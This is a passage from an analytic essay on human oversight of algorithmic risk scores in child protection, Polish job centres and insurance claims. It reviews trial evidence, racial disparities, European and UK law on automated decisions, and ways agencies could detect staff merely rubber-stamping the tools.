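| Staff with the tool | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 |
| Tool alone | 71 | 51 | 20 |

Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 because the screen labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the policy would have produced roughly as many investigations as the county carried out. This choice makes the tool look somewhat worse, since only one other threshold from 10 upwards gives a larger gap. But staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every threshold the researchers tried.

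The evidence on why staff departed from the tool comes from the same visits and interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors that Kawakami and colleagues used. In one case, the score was 20 and the family had used behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve little. In another case, a screener recommended investigating a family that scored 11. The report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and bad teeth, and she would have closed it if it had contained only one or two of these.

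Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little, for instance because they saw private therapists. Black families tend to have more of this contact, so correcting for it could narrow the racial gap even if nobody considered race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners, however, said they did consider race, to allow for callers who report Black families too readily.

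These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data, and the researchers showed staff figures on the racial gap before asking about it. The paper's counts also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Black children were more likely to be investigated on both sides of the threshold. Among children who scored 15 or more, staff closed the reports of 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of white children. Among those who scored less, staff investigated 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children.

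Staff departed from the tool so often that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates still fell from 20 points to 9. More Black than white children scored above the threshold, so closing many high-scoring reports and investigating many low-scoring ones brings the two rates closer, whatever the reason for each decision. The fall is therefore not by itself evidence that staff were correcting a racial bias. If they had departed from the tool equally often for both races, the gap would have been about 5 points. The larger gap doesn't prove that they treated Black families unfairly, because Black children above the threshold may have had higher scores or more serious allegations than white children above it.

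### The dispute over the comparison

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the tool's launch, using almost 80,000 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that staff were free to close. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Introducing the tool reduced this difference by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar scores, allegations and family details, the difference was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

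The objection is fair if the question is whether the tool made matters better or worse than before, but Cheng and colleagues were asking what would happen if the tool decided alone. Some critics fear that a county short of money might one day allow this, and the only way to estimate the effects is to use an imaginary policy. They also warn against crediting the tool with the fall from 11.3 to 9 points, because the county introduced it everywhere at once while other policies were changing. Rittenhouse and colleagues have a longer series of data and checked for earlier trends, but their design can't fully rule out the effects of such changes either.

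The two papers also measure fairness differently. If the county investigated every child who scored 15 or more, Black and white children with the same score would always get the same decision, so a comparison at equal scores, like the second one by Rittenhouse and colleagues, would show no gap. The same policy produces the 20-point gap in the table because Black children have higher scores on average. People who trust the score as a measure of need will prefer the comparison at equal scores. Those who think it partly measures how closely public agencies have watched a family will worry more about the overall gap.

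Both accounts of the workers can therefore be right. Before the tool, staff closed the reports of high-scoring white children more often than those of high-scoring Black children, and the high-risk default made such closures less common. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also shows that, among reports that should have carried the flag, investigations rose slightly more sharply for white children than for Black children. At lower scores, where there was no default, staff kept departing from the score in ways that brought the two groups' overall rates closer together.

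The default also seems to have had the more lasting effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the overall racial gap fell in the year of the launch and then widened again, while the reduction among the highest-scoring reports persisted. Among the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports in each period, several had very large racial gaps before the launch, and the gaps varied much less from screener to screener afterwards.

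To check whether investigating fewer Black families had left children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that staff closed without investigation although the child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports involving white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. The whole decrease came from reports with the highest scores, where the default had led staff to investigate many more families. Investigating more families would reduce missed cases even if the families were picked at random, so the decrease doesn't show that staff had become better at choosing whom to investigate. Reports with lower scores provide better evidence of improved choices, because fewer investigations ended without a removal and missed cases were no more common than before.

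The racial gap in removals within three months also shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. For this estimate, the researchers used abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### A field experiment with hospital records

Allegheny County gave the tool to everyone at once, so researchers there can only compare time periods. *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time a household came up, it was randomly assigned to have its scores shown to teams or hidden from them, and it stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams of about five people read out the allegation, looked up the score if it was available, and agreed on a decision. They were free to ignore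 the score. Their notes contain it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

The agency's own decisions shape child protection records, so the researchers judged success by statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. They built one index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment, including injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that proper care could have prevented.

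Children whose teams could see a score did better. Their index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Injury admissions fell 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this result just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). The largest change was among the worst-off, where access to the score cut the proportion of children in the top 1 percent of the index by 60 percent, or about 20 children. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.004 would normally be.

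For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, staff tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as the control group, which makes the result more convincing. However, the trial found no significant change in new reports or removals, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. It also belongs to a research programme led by two of the AFST's developers, although neither is an author.

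### Better choices at the same score

Teams with the tool investigated about 30 percent of reports, the same as teams without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. In both groups, a child with a score of 20 was hardly more likely to get a visit than a child with a low score. Children can still benefit from the tool. Suppose 100 children score 20, and ten of them will be badly hurt unless someone visits. A team without the score investigates 40 of the 100 and happens to reach four of the ten. A team with the score also investigates 40, but it thinks harder about each report and reaches eight. Both teams agree with the score 40 percent of the time, but the second protects twice as many children.

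In Colorado, children whose reports the teams closed came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score (0.06 standard deviations, significant at the 10 percent level). Random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, and the agency did not investigate any of these children, so the most likely reason is that teams with the tool were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent when teams did not. The investigators normally didn't know the score, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams sent them to see.

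Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising children's history with the agency, which let the team focus on what had changed and whether a visit would help. About 71 percent of the children had such a history, and someone had to search through it during the meeting. The score estimates a child's risk, so the team still has to judge how much a visit would reduce it. A child at high risk can gain little from another visit, and 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year.

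If this is right, the tool should have helped most with difficult reports, and it did. Nearly all the benefit came from reports where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", where the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or where the child had recently been in hospital. The evidence from the notes themselves is weaker. Mentions of family structure rose by only 4 percentage points, and the researchers chose the words to count with their explanation already in mind. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen, right or wrong, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

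They then asked whether the score alone would have done better. They ranked the children in the control group by score and considered a rule that would investigate the top 30 percent. They assumed, in the rule's favor, that no child would be worse off for losing a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, teams with the tool had slightly better results than the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. These results are a good argument against automating the decision, but the paper's abstract overstates the evidence in saying that people and algorithm together would outperform automation in efficiency.

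The trial's findings on race should also be read with caution. Without the tool, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, while with it the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

### Smaller effects elsewhere

Douglas County also ran a randomised trial, the one during which researchers filmed the meetings, but its results were much more modest. Grimon and Mills describe a 2022 evaluation of it by Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children fared better. It also assigned the tool to teams day by day instead of to households, so a family in the control group could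 come up again on a day when the team had the score, which would have made any benefit to children harder to see. The trial therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the better results in the larger county.

In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, access to the score hardly changed the overall rate of investigation. The rate was roughly 9 to 15 percentage points lower for low- and medium-risk reports, depending on the statistical controls, and did not clearly change for high-risk reports. When staff kept a low-risk case open, they were also more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation, which can put a parent on a state register. This benefits those families if the children were safe.

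The study can't show whether they were, because its records from before the launch did not reliably distinguish morning from afternoon meetings, and the researchers couldn't properly check whether the two had always differed. One table links use of the tool to fewer new reports about the same child within two years, but another links it to more, 56 percent against 51.

Another reason the effects faded after the first months, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest, may be that the tool's predictions became less accurate after the pandemic. They see a dilemma for agencies, because a tool that staff are free to ignore may change nothing, and managers who want it to matter may have to enforce it. One of their suggestions is that teams investigate high-scoring reports by default unless they explain why not, much like Allegheny County's protocol.

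The Colorado trial gives some reason to doubt that a compulsory visit would help everywhere. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the team closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above average when they had it. A compulsory visit would have caught many children whom teams without the tool missed. Teams with the tool already found most of these children, so the rule would mainly have added visits to families whose children had close to average levels of later harm. This comparison rests on few children (p = 0.07), and an office whose staff give little weight to scores might gain more from a default, as Allegheny County apparently did.

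A tool's effect can fade in criminal sentencing as well as in child protection. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, who often score high because youth is a strong predictor of reoffending. This leniency was a mistake if judged only by the risk of reoffending, but many judges would say that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and the score was never meant to measure blame.

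### Telling good departures from bad ones

A trial like the one in Colorado shows whether access to a score helps on average, but not which decisions it improved. Suppose access changes the team's decision on 10 of 100 reports. As a result, six children avoid an injury, two suffer one they would otherwise have escaped, and the other two changes make no difference. The trial will find four fewer injuries per 100 children. That is a good reason to give teams the score, but nobody can identify the two children it harmed, because each child is in only one group and nobody can observe what would have happened to that child in the other.

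The average also combines decisions that followed the score with decisions that did not. Chance determined who saw a score, but the teams chose when to disagree with it, presumably for reasons connected with the child's safety. If a child does well after a team closes a high-scoring report, the team may have judged the family correctly, or the family may have been one of the many high-scoring ones in which nothing happens anyway.

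Looking back at single cases can be just as misleading. If a child goes to hospital after the team has closed a high-scoring report, that doesn't prove the team should have followed the tool, because the injury may have been an accident that no visit would have prevented.

To test departures directly, an agency would have to decide at random some of the reports on which the team and the score disagree. It could defend this only for reports where either decision would be reasonable, and mistakes are unlikely to be worst in those cases. Researchers could instead compare children just above and just below Allegheny County's high-risk threshold, and Rittenhouse is working with others on a study of how investigations affect these children. The study should help show whether staff are right to close reports near the threshold, but not whether they are right to close the report of a child who scores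 20 or to investigate one who scores 3.

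## What automation levels and procedure manuals leave out

Few agencies have hospital records like Colorado's to show whether a tool helps anyone. Inspectors, judges and buyers usually start with a procedure manual and a statement that the tool advises while a person decides. The statement is often accurate, but it gives them little idea of what workers do with the advice.

### Four tools with the same label

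The table compares four tools that an engineer could all describe as advice to a human decision-maker. Gillingham studied the Queensland form, and Eiermann and colleagues studied the Douglas County score. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska use ministry figures and interviews with counsellors and unemployed people to describe the profiling program in Polish job centres. The Colossus column relies on the insurers' documents and the insider's account in Romano and Hunter's report.

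| | Queensland risk form | Douglas County score | Polish profiling | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official order | Complete the form, then decide | Decide, open the score, reconsider | Interview, enter answers, accept or change the profile | Enter the medical facts, then negotiate from the range |
| Observed order | Staff decided without using the form | As prescribed, but teams rarely changed their minds | As prescribed, but hurried, and some counsellors aimed for a profile | Some adjusters changed entries until the range suited them |
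| Who can disagree | The practitioner | The team, with a supervisor's approval | The counsellor, but not the unemployed person | The adjuster or a supervisor, depending on the insurer |
| Cost of disagreeing | No penalty reported | Possibly a second review | A written reason and a logged change | Approval, compliance reports or, at some insurers, effects on pay |
| What the record shows | A completed form | The score and the final decision | The answers, the profile and any change | The last entries and range, and earlier ones only if the insurer saves them |

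Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, though a later count put the share at just under 4 percent. In Douglas County, the score changed two decisions in 207 reports, and the Queensland practitioners did not use the risk form to make decisions. The same label therefore covers an office where staff leave nearly every computed result unchanged and offices where the result has little or no effect on decisions.

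The Polish figure of 0.58 percent measures more than obedience, however. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so they knew how. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many, 0.58 percent would mean an average of between one and two changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who ever made one.

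### Inputs, time and settings

The Polish program used 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists after talking to the unemployed person. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the lists so that people could not tailor their answers. One question, on what made it hard to find work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address. If the problem was hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills. Whatever the software calculated, some homeless people ended up in the third profile, which offered hardly any help.

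An automation level identifies who makes the final decision, but in these interviews the earlier decisions probably mattered more. For example, someone might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay were high enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute. The software then used her interpretation as if it were a fact about the person.

The label also leaves out how much time the worker has. In December 2014 the average profiling interview in Poland lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. The following year, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors had the authority to disagree with the result but little opportunity to do so. A counsellor who doubted it had to type a justification, and saw a green warning on the screen that the system recorded all changes.

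Officially, the profile reflected a person's "employment potential", but it also depended on decisions the counsellor could not see, including how to divide a budget. The ministry had adjusted the formula, partly for economic reasons, to put about 60 percent of unemployed people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. In 2015 it changed these targets to 70 and 15 percent, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Someone could therefore move from the third profile to the second even though their circumstances had not changed.

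Insurers can do something similar by tuning Colossus. According to Romano and Hunter, a manager can drag a line on a graph to lower the values, and the new values apply immediately to new claims. The adjuster's manual and the program's level of automation stay the same, as they do when an insurer starts to require a supervisor's approval for payments above the range.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish program, groups the influences on frontline oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on computers. But training the counsellors to resist this automation bias would not have given them longer interviews or let them see how the ministry had set the shares.

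Even an accurate description of practice goes out of date. Poland withdrew the profiling program in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found that the rules on the data the program used should have been in a statute. Queensland Child Safety's current policy, in operation since April 2025, omits the risk form. Agencies date each version of their manuals, but nobody records when staff stop paying attention to a score.

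### Human involvement in European law

People's legal rights can depend on whether an employee had real influence over an automated decision about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed in some circumstances, but generally with safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid these duties just by having an employee approve every result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and routinely applying computed profiles without any influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

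In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank might have been unable to explain the score.

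The ruling makes evidence about how staff use a tool legally important. Such a test would give different results for the four tools in the table, although European law does not govern child protection in Colorado or Queensland, or American insurers. A lawyer could argue that Polish job centres drew strongly on the profile because more than 99 percent of profiles went unchanged. The ministry could reply that counsellors had supplied two thirds of the answers, so the result was partly their own. It would be hard to argue that the Douglas County teams drew strongly on their score. The SCHUFA case also involved two organisations, and it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that calculates a score for its own staff.

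Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more fully automated decisions than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and ask for human intervention.

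An organisation that can pass off an employee's click as meaningful involvement would not have to offer those safeguards. The Polish interviews show why these matter, as one unemployed person had not been told about the profiling beforehand, did not know the result, and learned from the researcher that there were three profiles. There was also no appeal against the profile.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and services.

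These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses on that list, but did not change the oversight duty itself. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, regards the changes as mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU has only gained time.

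Some of the tools in the table might fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which could exclude a points-based questionnaire like the Polish one. The high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the valuation of injuries after a car accident. An unemployed person or a claimant is affected in much the same way whether the figure comes from a machine-learning model or a table of points.

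Training records can also make operators look more competent than they are. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists expertise among the things an operator should have. The Douglas County caseworkers all received three hours of mandatory training, but some told colleagues that they had not read the training materials, did not know which records the model used or did not understand what the scores meant.

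### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He found that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial tools seem acceptable without correcting them. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the worker who missed the error, and the vendor can say its product only gave advice.

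The Polish program fits this argument well. A counsellor could change one person's profile, but she could not change the fixed shares, add homelessness to the list of obstacles or create services for people in the third profile, so her final say did not answer objections to any of these. Colossus raises a similar problem of responsibility. According to Romano and Hunter, each insurer signed an agreement with the vendor that made the insurer responsible for all tuning decisions, while insurers could point out that adjusters made the individual settlements.

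Evidence from child protection offers a partial reply to Green. It counts against his first point if he means that people add nothing to a tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that Allegheny County's screeners often departed from scores that a software fault had made wrong. In the Colorado trial described in *Better Together?*, children did better when teams could see a score and were free to ignore it. Baron and colleagues report that in Northampton County, where supervisors kept their discretion, access to a score was followed by fewer new maltreatment reports, with no evidence of wider racial disparities.

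But the workers in these studies did more than check a computer's result. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the family's records to compare with a wrong score. A job centre counsellor who has spent four minutes filling in a questionnaire has much less information. The two trials also tested whether a useful score improved decisions, not whether staff could limit the harm from a bad one. The reply therefore works for offices where staff have time and independent information, but it does not justify a law that assumes every office is like that.

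Green (2022) proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Elected or other democratic bodies would then review the case before an agency could adopt the tool. This would have opened the Polish formula to public debate before it was used to sort anyone. But evidence collected before a launch may not hold afterwards, as the contrast between Douglas County's rehearsals and its real meetings suggests.

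In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling compare the draft AI Act's articles on human oversight and quality management, and argue that lawmakers should concentrate on mandatory quality management in public administration, a remedy that continues after the launch. A quality manager could look for a badly worded question across thousands of cases, which no single counsellor can do. She would still need to know whether the counsellors were making decisions or only approving the software's results.

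### Records that could reveal de facto automation

In de facto automation, a person formally decides, but the tool determines the outcome. There is little guidance on how to detect this. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a set of recommendations on public benefits from the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes a lack of research on what oversight should look like in practice. But the field studies suggest several things an agency could record, and ways each record might mislead it.

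The most informative record would be the worker's own judgment, entered and locked before she sees the tool's output. But if managers count how often workers then change their minds, workers may enter whatever they expect the tool to recommend. A worker in a hurry could enter "investigate" every time and make her real decision later.

Asking for an early judgment may also change what the agency is trying to measure. People tend to defend a choice once they have committed to it, as the Douglas County teams did. An agency could limit this effect by asking for an early judgment only in a random sample of cases. If final decisions in the sample differed from those in other cases, the agency would know that asking the question had affected them.

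Software can also record how long the output was on the screen before the worker confirmed a decision. If the time is too short for the task, that is good evidence that the worker skipped part of it or rushed. Nobody can ask 16 questions properly in two minutes, for example, and the Polish ministry's own system had recorded the length of the interviews. Long times are much weaker evidence of thought, because the worker may have answered the phone or gone to lunch. If managers set a minimum time, workers can leave the window open while they do something else. In a team meeting, one person opens the screen and reads the score aloud, so the recorded time doesn't measure how long the others considered it.

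When a tool depends on workers' answers, the agency should keep every version of each answer, with the time of each change. Several changes to one answer within a minute suggest that the worker was aiming for a particular result. The log won't identify workers who know the tool well enough to get the result they want on the first attempt, or who work out their answers on paper beforehand. It also wouldn't have identified the counsellor who recorded homelessness as too much competition, since she never revised the answer.

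Written reasons for overrides can show whether workers have information that the tool lacks. But a worker who has to explain only her disagreements can save time by agreeing, as in Allegheny County. An agency could instead ask for a reason in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not the worker followed the tool. Workers will soon start using standard phrases, especially if the software offers a menu. Reviewers can compare the reasons with the casenotes, but Saxena and colleagues' comparison of notes and risk ratings suggests that two records by the same worker may disagree even if she was honest in both.

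Because of these problems, somebody also has to watch the work. Suppose workers approve the output in 5 percent of decisions without considering the case. An observer who sat in on 60 randomly chosen decisions would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), if the workers behaved normally. They may not, particularly if the observer is a manager. Outside researchers who promise not to report individuals would probably see more typical work. Even they could mistake an experienced worker's quick decision for a thoughtless one, so they should ask the worker about the case immediately afterwards.

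Clients could supply evidence that no log contains. CDT recommends that people who currently receive benefits have a meaningful say in decisions about AI. An agency could ask a sample of them whether the worker mentioned the tool, asked each question and discussed the result. Their memories will be imperfect, and people who were refused help may be angrier than others. But if half of them report never being asked questions that have answers recorded in their files, that should be enough to show the agency there is a problem.

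The records are more useful in combination. Suppose a screener first decides to close a report, then sees a recommendation to investigate, accepts it after four seconds and adds nothing to the notes. One such case proves little, since she may have noticed that she had misread a date of birth. If 90 percent of her disagreements with the tool end this way, and colleagues who review the files without the recommendation would have closed most of the reports, she is probably deferring to the tool. The agency would then have to find out why. Her workload may be the cause, so it would be a mistake to use the records mainly to discipline her. Workers who expect to be disciplined will also have more reason to game the records.

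### Where formal levels are useful

Automation levels are well suited to designing tools. Before a tool goes into use, an agency has to specify whether the software may close a report by itself, must wait for confirmation, or may only display a score. The agency can test the finished product against that specification in an afternoon, but it cannot observe how staff use the tool until they start using it. The specification also matters when something breaks, because a fault in software that can act without a person can affect thousands of cases before anyone opens a file.

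The levels are also useful for comparison if researchers treat them as a description of the design. For example, researchers studying the effect of Allegheny County's high-risk protocol need a term for the difference between displaying a score and proposing a decision. Researchers can also compare organisations that use the same design, such as the insurers that ran the Colossus program under strict and lenient rules.

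Procedure manuals are useful in a similar way, because an auditor can identify a departure only if there is a rule to depart from. In Los Angeles, state auditors could count late safety assessments only because the county had set a deadline. A parent who wants to complain that nobody assessed her child's safety in time also needs that written deadline.
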